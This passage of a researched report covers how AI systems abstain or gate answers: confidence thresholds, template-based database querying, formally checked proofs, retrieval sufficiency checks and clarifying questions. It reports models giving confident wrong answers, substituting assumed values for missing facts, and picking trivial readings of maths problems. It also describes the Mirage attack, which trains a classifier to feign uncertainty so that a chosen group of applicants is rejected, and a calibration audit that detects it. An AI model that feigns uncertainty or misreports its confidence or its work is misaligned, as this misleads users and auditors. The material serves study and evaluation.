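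where $\gamma$ is the reward for abstaining. With these payoffs, it pays to answer only above 0.7. The prompt also asks for a confidence figure and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. The table compares PopQA results for the full prompt with those for the question alone. The last two columns come from multiplying the published rates.

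| Model | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 56% | 53% → 36% | 45 → 36 | 52 → 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% → 71% | 44% → 32% | 56 → 48 | 44 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% → 45% | 68% → 52% | 31 → 22 | 66 → 23 |

The prompt prevented about three to five wrong answers for every correct answer lost, a good result for a change that needs no training. It also compares well with merely telling models to say "I don't know" when unsure, which left GPT-5 mini answering 29% of questions and Llama 0.2%. All three models are small and considerably weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those.

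However, the models were not really applying the threshold. A model that answered only when it was at least 70% likely to be right would get at most 30% of its answers wrong. All three got more than that wrong, Llama by a wide margin. In separate runs with GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for an error from 1 point to 100. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.994, so the model should have answered almost nothing on a question set this hard, but the error rate among its answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%.

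Raising the reward for abstaining did change the model's behaviour. With 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a correct answer, abstaining always scores higher than answering. The error rate among answers fell to 28.5%, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. It apparently treated the point values as general encouragement to be careful or bold. *I-CALM* also includes a version without the request for a confidence figure. Coverage in that version fell from 56% to 25%, so the request seems to keep the model from abstaining indiscriminately.

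A prompt like this can improve the answers that reach the gate, but it is a poor replacement for the gate, because software that compares a score with 0.994 will withhold every answer that scores lower. Ranking answers by stated confidence and releasing the top 56% gave GPT-5 mini an error rate of 32%, against 36% with the full prompt, although the prompt did better on the other two models. Zong and colleagues also show how to combine the approaches, by turning the confidence figures their prompt elicits into a release rule with a guarantee, using the same Clopper–Pearson bound as Dong and Shinnou.

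### Who sets the penalty?

$L$ can't be calculated, because it expresses how much somebody minds being misled. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. The stakes can also depend on who is asking. A novelist and a nurse may ask for the fatal dose of the same drug, and the system often can't tell which is which. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty alongside each test question, so a model can adjust to it.

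AI companies have published general norms instead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking shows only that $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above zero. Penalties of 0.01 and 1,000 both fit it, but they imply confidence thresholds of about 0.01 and 0.999.

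OpenAI's accompanying advice is more helpful. Models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and be more careful when a mistake could cause financial loss or physical injury. A model asked for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin" (a string of 32 characters that a short program can compute exactly) should recommend a tool instead of guessing. But OpenAI's default is to answer with a qualification, and abstention is a fallback. In an example with a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model immediately says the question is too hard, but as only a minor issue if the model tries and then admits failure, or gives a flawed solution and points out the doubtful assumption. A fail-closed system would treat the last two differently, because the flawed solution gives the user a wrong answer.

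OpenAI classes this advice as a guideline, the lowest of five levels of authority for instructions. Developers and users can override it, even implicitly through context. By default, models should also express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. This makes conversation more natural, but users who want to apply their own confidence threshold have to ask for a number.

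OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganises the Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged, with guidelines still "weak defaults".

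Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic describes honesty as close to an absolute rule, which gives the norm more weight than a guideline, but again it gives no number. Calibration also doesn't determine when to abstain. A model that answers "I'm 40% sure it was 1847" can be perfectly calibrated, and whether the user should see that answer still depends on $L$.

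The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) for organisations, not models. It asks them to document a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output, and to show that the system can fail safely, especially when used beyond those limits. This is the closest of the three to a fail-closed requirement, but each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

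In practice, the operator of a system sets the penalty for an error, $L$, often without realising it. Any threshold $t$ on a calibrated score implies a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. A company that releases answers above 0.6 is treating an error as one and a half times as bad as a correct answer is good, and a company that uses 0.95 is treating it as 19 times as bad. Calculating the implied penalty is a useful check, because people who would approve a threshold of 0.6 for a medical helpline might not approve a penalty of 1.5.

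The operator usually isn't the one harmed by a wrong answer, but may lose customers if the system abstains too often. There is a good case for letting users choose a stricter setting and, for dangerous subjects, for having a minimum that the operator can't lower. A software gate can support several settings at once, provided the developer has calibrated each of them.

Published norms also matter only as far as models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such documents and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. In more recent tests by OpenAI, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec, but an overall score could hide poor results on uncertainty. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report an evaluation for each behaviour in their specifications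 or explain why they haven't done one. It gives "Express uncertainty" as an example of a behaviour specific enough to evaluate.

### Uncertainty as a pretext

An operator who controls the threshold can also misuse it. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain groups of applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator, so the lender's model labels its predictions about them "uncertain", and the lender puts them through a slow, demanding review until many give up. The records show few rejections, and the system looks cautious.

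Rabanser and colleagues built such a system to show that the threat is practical. Their attack, Mirage, trains a classifier normally on most cases, but for a chosen group it pushes the model towards nearly equal probabilities for every outcome, with a slight preference for the correct one. With two outcomes and a preference of 0.1, for example, the correct one gets 0.55 and the other 0.45. The model's best guess is still right, so an audit of its accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. But a confidence of 0.55 is below any demanding threshold, so the gate rejects the whole group.

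The attack does leave a trace in the model's calibration. If the model reports 55% confidence for applicants about whom it is right 95% of the time, the 40-point gap is hard to explain as genuine uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose that an auditor run the model on a reference dataset and measure its calibration error. Because a dishonest lender might use a different model for the audit or make up the confidence figures, they add zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the lender prove the figures came from the model in use without revealing the model. In their experiments, the audit detected the miscalibration that Mirage caused.

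The audit works only if the reference dataset includes enough of the affected group. If the group makes up 2% of the dataset, a gap of 0.40 for those people adds only 0.008 to the overall calibration error, which could easily fall within the auditor's tolerance. An auditor should therefore measure calibration separately for each group that might suffer discrimination, and has to know in advance which groups those are. A large gap doesn't prove bad intent, since an honestly built model can be underconfident about people who were rare in its training data. Those people still lose the service, so a regulator may want the operator to fix the model whatever the cause.

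Rabanser and colleagues studied classifiers, but a dishonest operator has easier methods with a chatbot. The operator could leave the model unchanged and apply a higher threshold to some users, or add a hidden instruction telling the model to say it doesn't know about certain subjects. A calibration audit of the model would detect neither. To detect a higher threshold, an auditor would need the settings of the gate that applies it and the gate's record of scores and decisions. To detect a hidden instruction, the auditor would need a different test, such as sending matched questions from accounts that differ only in the characteristic at issue and comparing how often each gets an answer.

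## How can a system establish that a question is answerable before it answers?

A gate that uses a confidence threshold needs a candidate answer to score. A system can instead check whether a question is answerable before producing any answer, which avoids estimating how likely the answer is to be right. This works well for some kinds of question, but its use as a general method is limited by computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve.

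### A limit on systems that may abstain

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a system that receives yes-or-no questions and must eventually reply Yes, No or Abstain. It defines the system as *sound* if every Yes and every No it gives is correct. The system *covers* a set of questions if it replies Yes or No to all of them. Abstaining never makes a system unsound, so a system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing. Developers therefore need to know how much a sound system can cover.

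Given a standard, consistent list of axioms for arithmetic, a sentence about whole numbers that uses addition and multiplication is provable if a proof of it from the axioms exists, and refutable if a proof of its negation exists. Some sentences are neither. No computer program can answer Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest.

Imamura's argument uses the system to sort sentences into two groups. Let $A$ be the set of provable sentences, $B$ the set of refutable ones, and $S$ the set of sentences to which the system answers Yes. If the system met the goal, $S$ would contain everything in $A$ and nothing in $B$:

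$$A \subseteq S \subseteq \mathbb{N} \setminus B$$

where $\mathbb{N}$ stands for all the sentences, each coded as a number. A set like $S$ *separates* $A$ from $B$. A program could tell whether any sentence belongs to $S$ by running the system and reading its reply. But logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. The two sets are *computably inseparable*. The same argument applies to any computably inseparable pair where the right answer is Yes on one side and No on the other: no computable system can be sound and also cover both sides.

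The inseparability follows from a sentence that refers to itself. Let $F$ be any program that always replies. Using Gödel's methods, we can write a sentence $G$ of arithmetic that amounts to "$F$ does not answer Yes to $G$". If $F$ answers Yes, we can reproduce that finite calculation from the axioms and so refute $G$, which means $F$ has answered Yes to a refutable sentence. If $F$ answers No or Abstain, we can prove from the axioms that it did not answer Yes, so $G$ is provable and $F$ has failed to answer Yes to it. A sound $F$ must therefore abstain on $G$, even though $G$ has a proof.

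A program can search for a proof and a refutation of a sentence at the same time, and it will eventually find one if either exists. If neither exists, it will search forever. Imamura counts abstention as a reply that the user can see, so an endless search does not qualify. A practical system has to stop searching at some point, and it will then abstain on some sentences that a longer search would have settled.

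A gate that inspects finished answers has a similar limit. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that could in principle produce any text. They prove that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true, so a gate that blocks every false one must also block infinitely many true ones.

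These results don't rule out useful systems. Some domains are *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can settle every question in them. One is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Imamura notes that the obstruction disappears there, although a particular language model may still get the answers wrong. The results also don't predict how often errors or needless refusals will occur. The "infinitely many" sentences may include none that a user would ask about, and Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. In practice, designers can choose a domain in which a program can decide which questions are answerable. Questions about the contents of a company's database often qualify, because the tables are finite and a query over them ends.

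### Structural abstention

The database system in *Never the Number* uses what Wu calls *structural abstention*, meaning it is built so that a request it cannot answer can't be turned into a database query. Wu uses the term *statistical abstention* for scoring a candidate answer and applying a threshold. Structural abstention has no score to calibrate, but the system can answer only the kinds of question that somebody has prepared it for.

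The design's one rule is that a component that can fabricate may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. A language model can therefore help work out what the user wants, but it can't calculate the answer or write the query that does. Wu divides the work into four roles.

| Role | Task | Can a language model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Record what the user has specified and leave the rest blank | Yes |
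| Elicitor | Choose and word the next question to the user | Yes |
| Grounder | Match the request to a question the system can answer, or report failure | No |
| Compiler | Turn the matched question into a database query | No |

The grounder must never return an approximation. Wu argues that a language model can't be trusted with this role because it can't signal failure in a way that other software can reliably distinguish from an answer. The compiler must always produce the same query for the same question.

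The grounder works from a pool of a few thousand templates, which are questions with blanks for details such as a product or a city. For each template, someone who knows the database records in advance which table holds the answer, which column corresponds to each blank, and how to combine the figures. The pool is therefore a complete list of the questions the system can answer, and developers can extend it by adding templates.

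After each message from the user, the system updates its record of the request. It checks the details for conflicts and asks the user to resolve any it finds. It also asks for missing details, suggests alternatives and confirms complete questions. The compiler runs only after the user has confirmed a question.

### Tracing a sales query

In one of Wu's examples, a sales manager types "sales". The interpreter records that the user wants a sales figure, but it has no product or place to record. The system asks for more details, and the manager replies "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton". The record now contains a product family, a measure, a class of store and a city.

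The software then reduces this record to a row of ones and zeros that shows which types of detail are present. The row leaves out the values, so it is the same for phones as for tablets. Every template has its own row, so the software finds candidates mostly by looking them up. It also compares the wording of the request with the templates, which could lead it to pick the wrong one. The confirmation step lets the user notice such a mistake. In this example, the system asks whether the manager means "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?"

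If the manager agrees, the compiler takes the table and columns from the template's record and fills in the values. It builds the query from small pieces, such as a filter, a comparison or a total, each with fixed rules for writing it in SQL, the standard language for database queries, so the pool doesn't need a separate template for every threshold or ranking. The database runs the query and does the arithmetic, and the system puts the result into a sentence.

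The templates prevent the system from returning an ambiguous total without warning. Suppose the manager asks for sales across both premium-tier and standard authorised stores. In Wu's example, a store can belong to both classes. If, for illustration, the premium-tier stores sold 3,000 phones, the standard ones sold 4,000, and stores in both classes account for 1,000 of each figure, adding the two gives 7,000 although the stores sold only 6,000. The manager might want either total, or a separate figure for each class. Wu's system detects the conflict and asks the manager to choose one class at a time. A language model that writes its own query would probably return one of the totals without mentioning the overlap.

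However, the question that the manager confirms doesn't specify a period, so the system has to supply one. In another of Wu's examples, a user asks for "phone sales in Riverton" and immediately receives a figure for 27 January 2024, a date the user never gave. The reply includes the date, so an attentive user can spot the assumption. But this is the same kind of error as assuming the length of a loan, and the confirmation step prevents it only if the confirmed question includes every detail that changes the answer. Wu recognises this danger when discussing financial reports, where a confirmation that omits the accounting basis would be worse than none because it gives false assurance.

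### What structural abstention guarantees

Wu's main guarantee is that no language model produces the returned figure. Anyone can also reconstruct the query from the confirmed question, without a log of what a model did. When the system can't handle a request, it refuses instead of inventing a number.

The guarantee about figures depends on how the system writes its final sentence. Wu allows a language model to phrase the reply, and a model could miscopy 5,100 as 51,000. Wu describes this step as filling in a template from a small set of results, which is safe if ordinary code inserts the number. If a model rewrote the whole sentence, the developer would need to check that the figure was unchanged.

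The design doesn't guarantee that a template is right. If its author chose the wrong table, everyone who asks that question gets a wrong figure, presented as confidently as a correct one. Such an error is easier to fix than a fabrication because it is the same every time, and correcting one record corrects all later answers. Users can also confirm a question without reading it properly, especially if they have to confirm dozens a day. The design also doesn't guarantee that the system can answer any particular share of questions.

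Wu recommends the approach only when users take the answer as fact because they can't or won't inspect the query, their questions fall into a small number of recurring forms, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. If the questions vary too much, the pool will never cover enough of them. An analyst who reads SQL and is investigating an unusual pattern meets none of the three conditions, and Wu says such a user is better off with a model that writes queries freely.

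The evidence for the design is one case study. Wu led the project at Apple between 2021 and 2024, and the system was in production for about two years, which shows that a small team could build and run it. But Wu publishes no figures on accuracy, speed or use, and the team never measured how often the system answered, asked for more details or listed alternatives. Wu acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the central claim, that visible refusals serve these users better than fluent errors. A suitable test would give the same questions to a system that visibly refuses and one that answers fluently even when wrong, and count how many errors the users notice.

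By the end of the project, the team was moving from this system to an agent that looks up names and dates with tools and then writes the query itself. The database still does the arithmetic, but the model can change the result by inventing a filter, so the new design breaks Wu's rule. Wu lists fluent wrong answers as the new design's failure mode. The team evidently came to value broader coverage enough to accept that risk.

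Wu now favours combining a fixed system, which would answer questions that match a template, with an agent that would attempt the rest. A statistical gate could filter the agent's answers before release. This seems the most promising version, because common questions would keep their guarantee and unusual ones would no longer be refused automatically. The unsolved problem is how to show users that some answers are less reliable without making them distrust all of them.

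### Machine-checked proofs

A system that answers mathematical questions can cover a much wider range than a template pool and still require proof before it answers. No program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, but a program can easily check whether a text is a valid formal proof. A model can therefore search for a proof by any method, including guesswork, and the system releases the result only if the checker accepts it.

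In formal proof checking, someone writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Coq, where every step must follow from fixed rules. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps, regardless of how confident the model is. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs, explains that the kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

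*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes such a gate in Aria, a system of agents that writes proofs for Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. One agent drafts a proof and submits it to Coq. If Coq rejects it, another agent receives the error message and the unfinished goal, revises the proof and resubmits it. This continues until Coq accepts the proof or the agents reach a limit on attempts. A third agent then tidies the accepted proof, and Coq checks every rewrite. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules in about 16 days, without human help after the start.

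Different models can also share the work. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language and Claude helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. An error by either model would have mattered only if Lean's proof-checking kernel had accepted it.

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question somebody asked. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so the kernel accepts "3 − 5 = 0" as a theorem. A translator who forgot this convention could obtain a valid proof of the wrong claim. The risk is greater when a model does the translation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks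 for a proof. A separate checker verifies the proof's steps, but somebody still has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem.

This comparison serves the same purpose as Wu's confirmation step, but the reader must understand both the mathematics and Lean. It matters even for the most prominent results. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI released a Lean version of its proof that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. Anyone can run the checker on it. The official Millennium Prize problem offers four alternative statements to prove, and OpenAI's proof establishes those labelled C and D. Readers therefore need to know which statement the Lean file contains as well as that it passed.

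A machine-checked proof may also be hard to learn from. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how people then had to work out the argument in readable form. If the checker never accepts a proof, the failed search doesn't show whether the statement is false, impossible to prove from the axioms, or true with a proof that the model didn't find.

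### Agents that return no solution

Formal proofs take extra work, so many mathematical agents write in ordinary language and use a language model as the checker. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, Google DeepMind's Aletheia. One part of the agent writes a solution, a second, the verifier, looks for errors, and a third revises the solution. Aletheia returns a solution only if the verifier approves it within a set number of attempts, and otherwise reports failure. The developers suspected that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in exchange for greater accuracy, because they have little time to check solutions themselves.

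The verifier is useful because a model can often find errors in a finished proof that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's long working notes make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. Checking the proof without those notes removes that influence. But the verifier's approval is still a language model's judgement and doesn't prove that the solution is right. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that two other mathematical agents, Danus and Ansatz, also accept intermediate claims on a language model's judgement.

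The best-known test of whether Aletheia abstains used First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. In February 2026, Feng, Jung and colleagues ran two versions of the agent on these problems (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). Both versions returned solutions to the same six problems. For the other four, they either output "No solution found" or produced nothing before the time limit. The table compares these results with the agent's results on other problem sets.

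| Problems | Solutions returned | Correct among those returned |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad level) | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| FutureMath Basic (doctoral exercises) | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| First Proof, version A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| First Proof, version B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 13 of the 200 that graders could settle |

The DeepMind team reports six correct solutions out of six on First Proof, but that counts the better of two attempts at each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. A user with only one version would have received one or two bad solutions among the six. Experts also disagreed about one of the solutions counted as correct, which five of seven accepted.

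Aletheia did much worse on the Erdős problems. It abstained on about 70% of them, yet 137 of the 200 solutions that graders could settle were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but useless because they answered a reading of the problem that Erdős clearly hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial. Only 13 answered the intended problem. The results were worse partly because this test used an older model, from November 2025. The problems were also much harder, so a far larger share of the proposed solutions were probably wrong before they reached the verifier, and more wrong solutions passed it.

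The 50 useless solutions have a different cause. Aletheia's developers found that it tended to choose the easiest interpretation of an ambiguous problem. The proofs were valid, so checking them more carefully would not have helped. As with a formal proof, a person or system has to check that the solution answers the question that was asked.

Adding another model-based check helped only partly. For First Proof, the team had Gemini 3 Deep Think label each of Aletheia's solutions correct, fixable or wrong. Deep Think rejected a solution to Problem 3 that Aletheia's own verifier had approved. It also labelled version A's solution to Problem 7 fixable and revised it, but experts found a critical flaw in the revised solution.

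A stricter checker can make the opposite mistake and reject a good proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an agent on version B's solution to the same problem, which all three experts had accepted. The agent failed to validate it in three runs. It accepted the proof only after being given an assumption the proof had left unstated and a sketch of a reference solution. Mathematicians leave many conventions unstated, so a system that rejects every proof with a gap will withhold good proofs as well as bad ones.

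The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, required four systems to submit a solution to each of ten new problems, with no option to abstain (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The prompt for one system, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". The systems submitted 39 of the 40 possible solutions, and a technical fault accounted for the missing one. All four submitted an answer to a problem on which none had made substantial progress, and on another problem one system tried to prove the opposite of the truth. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, but a reader couldn't take the presence of a solution as a sign that it was right. Detail wasn't a reliable sign either, because referees found that the systems often worked through routine steps meticulously and passed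 quickly over the hardest ones.

### Do the retrieved documents contain the answer?

Most questions people ask chatbots have neither a template nor a formal proof. A common approach is to retrieve documents and have the model answer from them. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose checking whether the documents contain enough information before relying on the answer. They call a set of documents sufficient if a plausible, definitive answer to the question can be found in it. A relevant document may not be sufficient. For example, a document that says only that Ali lives in Paris doesn't establish which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. A further sentence about his taking a train from Paris to Marseille would show that he lives in France.

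This check needs only the question and the documents, so it can run before the model writes an answer. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one worked example and had it apply the definition to 115 cases that people had labelled. It was right 93% of the time. The published rates imply that it wrongly accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient cases and wrongly rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. That is good for a check of this kind, but the sample is too small to establish a low error rate. If the true rate of wrong acceptance were 15%, a sample of 53 insufficient cases would produce four or fewer wrong acceptances about one time in ten.

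Under this definition, documents are sufficient if they support an answer, even if that answer is false. An outdated web page that names the previous head of a company would count as sufficient. The check also doesn't verify that the model will use the documents correctly. Joren and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers even with sufficient documents, sometimes because they failed to combine facts from several places. A developer would therefore still need to compare the finished answer with the documents.

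A check of this kind is particularly useful because retrieval can make a model less likely to abstain. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of the extra answers were correct, but the models also answered many questions that the documents didn't contain enough information to answer. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

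A gate that withholds an answer whenever the documents are insufficient would also withhold many correct answers, since the models were right on 35 to 62% of such questions. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, or had learned all but one fact, which the documents supplied. Other times it guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. The gate can't distinguish these cases. Losing all these answers is probably too much for general use, but it may be reasonable for a medical service, because an answer from memory has no source that a clinician can check.

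Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence. A simple statistical model uses both to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the system abstains when that estimate exceeds a chosen level. For the same share of questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% in most comparisons. It made no difference for Gemma 27B, a smaller model, on a set of questions that require several linked facts. One possible reason is that the checker used in this experiment read long documents in pieces and accepted them only if a single piece was sufficient. If one piece names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither is enough on its own to answer where the film's director was born.

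## When should a system ask for missing information?

Retrieval can't supply facts that only the user knows, such as the length of a loan or the weight of a dog. The user could give either in a few words, but the system must first notice that something is missing and identify which fact would settle the answer. If it only notices that something is missing, it can only say that it needs more details, and the user has to guess what to add. Wu's database system can ask precise questions because each template lists the details it requires, but a general chatbot has no such list.

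### Noticing a gap and identifying it

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify a missing fact, using problems that lack exactly one. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has left, or $y = x_0 - x_1$ with $x_1 = 1$. The model should ask how many eggs she started with, $x_0$, because the problem already gives $x_1$. It picks its question from a list that includes "No questions needed". Software can work out the right choices from the equations, so nobody has to judge the quality of each question.

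The benchmark covers school mathematics (in words and as equations), logic puzzles about an imaginary person called Alice, and planning problems in which the model must rearrange blocks without knowing their full starting position. OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question for 98% of the equations and 91% of the word problems, but for only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems. No model scored above 50% on either of the harder sets. A conventional search program limited to ten steps scored 99.8% on logic and 94% on planning. Some of the difference between subjects may come from the number of questions the model had to choose from, which averaged fewer than four in mathematics and about 40 elsewhere. In practice, a system has no list to choose from and must write the question itself.

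Models that could solve a complete problem didn't always ask a good question when a fact was missing. Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve, but this raised the model's score for choosing questions on the logic puzzles by at most about one percentage point. They also tested whether models noticed that information was missing, by letting them either answer or reply "not sure". That reply was correct for about 42% of the planning problems, but without step-by-step reasoning, three leading models gave it for only 0.7% to 4.6%. Noticing a gap and choosing the right question were only weakly related, with rank correlations of about 0.1 in logic and planning and below 0.3 in mathematics, so a developer needs to test both. AbstentionBench's underspecified questions test only noticing, because any form of abstention counts as a success.

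All of those models date from 2024 or early 2025. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) report more recent results on QuestBench's word problems in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They combined these problems with questions from AbstentionBench and tested open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also analysed 83 people's responses to a small selection of the questions. Every model was worse than the people at recognising unanswerable questions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

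The models typically identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carried on anyway. In some failures, the model filled the gap with a typical figure, such as a common number of students on a campus, and used it in the calculation. Tsvilodub and colleagues try to train models to act on the gaps they identify. A gate that checks the reasoning could also stop the answer once a gap appears there.

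### When a question is worth a turn

Even a well-chosen question takes up the user's time, so a system should ask only when the expected gain from the reply exceeds the cost of the turn. The earlier scoring, in which a correct answer earns 1 point and an error costs $L$, can include questions at a cost of $c$ points each. If the answer is certain to be right once the user has replied, asking is worth $1-c$. The system should ask if

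$$1-c > \max\{0,\; p-(1-p)L\}$$

where $p$ is the probability that an answer given now would be right. The right-hand side is the value of the better alternative, abstaining or answering.

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the system would answer correctly if it knew which one the user meant. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and asking a question loses 0.2. The expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering now, 0 for abstaining and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for asking, so the system should ask. If the probabilities are 95% and 5% and an error loses only 1 point, the system should answer now, because the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 for asking.

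Rearranging the formula shows that answering beats asking only if

$$p > 1-\frac{c}{1+L}$$

provided that a question costs less than 1 point. With a penalty of 3 and a cost of 0.2, this threshold is 0.95, compared with a threshold of 0.75 for choosing between answering and abstaining. Between 0.75 and 0.95, answering is better than staying silent but asking is better than either. A gate should therefore be stricter when it can ask the user than when it can't.

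Assuming that a reply settles the matter is optimistic. In the same example, if the system is right only 90% of the time after a reply, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. At 80%, it is worth 0 points. A system that often misunderstands replies therefore has less reason to ask.

### Would the reply change the answer?

A system needn't ask for missing information if no possible reply would change its answer. For example, the CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If nobody has recorded whether a patient has high blood pressure, the system needn't ask about a patient who has already had a stroke, because the total is at least 2 either way.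 For an 80-year-old with none of the other risk factors, the total is 2 with high blood pressure and 1 without it, so the system has to ask to know whether the patient is at high risk.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi et al., 2026) uses 16 such scores to test whether models can tell these situations apart. The known facts allow a lowest total $S_{\min}$ and a highest total $S_{\max}$. They settle the result when $S_{\min} \ge T$ or $S_{\max} < T$, where $T$ is the threshold. Otherwise the model should reply "Unable to determine". The benchmark tests each model only on scores it can explain correctly, so its errors can't be due to not knowing the rules.

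The eight models were almost always right when they had complete information. When missing facts left the result open, the share of responses that correctly said so ranged from 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick). A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2's share to 57%. Across all models, 102 of the 125 errors made with that prompt came from assuming a plausible value for a missing item.

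A further instruction to choose "Unable to determine" when uncertain raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the open cases from 60% to 77%, but it cut Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 81% to 62% on cases where the known facts did settle the result. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that prompts change how often models abstain without helping them abstain in the right cases. For a rule as explicit as a clinical score, a developer can avoid this problem by using ordinary code to calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and ask for the missing information only if the threshold lies between them.

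In medicine, premature closure means settling on a conclusion before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for it on 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. When a question lacked context that physicians considered necessary but contained no obvious sign of danger, the models gave an inappropriately definite response between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of the time. When the question lacked context but sounded urgent, the range was 5% to 36%.

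The asking rule justifies fewer questions when an error would do little harm, but not rates this high where physicians had judged that more context was needed. A question may also sound harmless only because the patient left out the worrying part. A prompt telling models to clarify, abstain or refer urgent cases reduced the overall rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points. It didn't make them more hesitant on questions that already had enough context, where they asked for clarification or escalated about 3.5% of the time with or without the prompt. Language models graded these responses, so the exact rates are less certain than those for the clinical scores.

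Handler and colleagues also removed the correct option from 495 multiple-choice medical questions and told the models they could abstain. The models still picked a wrong option 53 to 82% of the time. The safety prompt cut the average rate from about 70% to 48%.

Newer models don't necessarily ask users for more information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, found that the model "seeks much less context than GPT-5.2" in health conversations. This made it more precise when the user had already supplied enough information and weaker when something might be missing.

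### Images that never arrived

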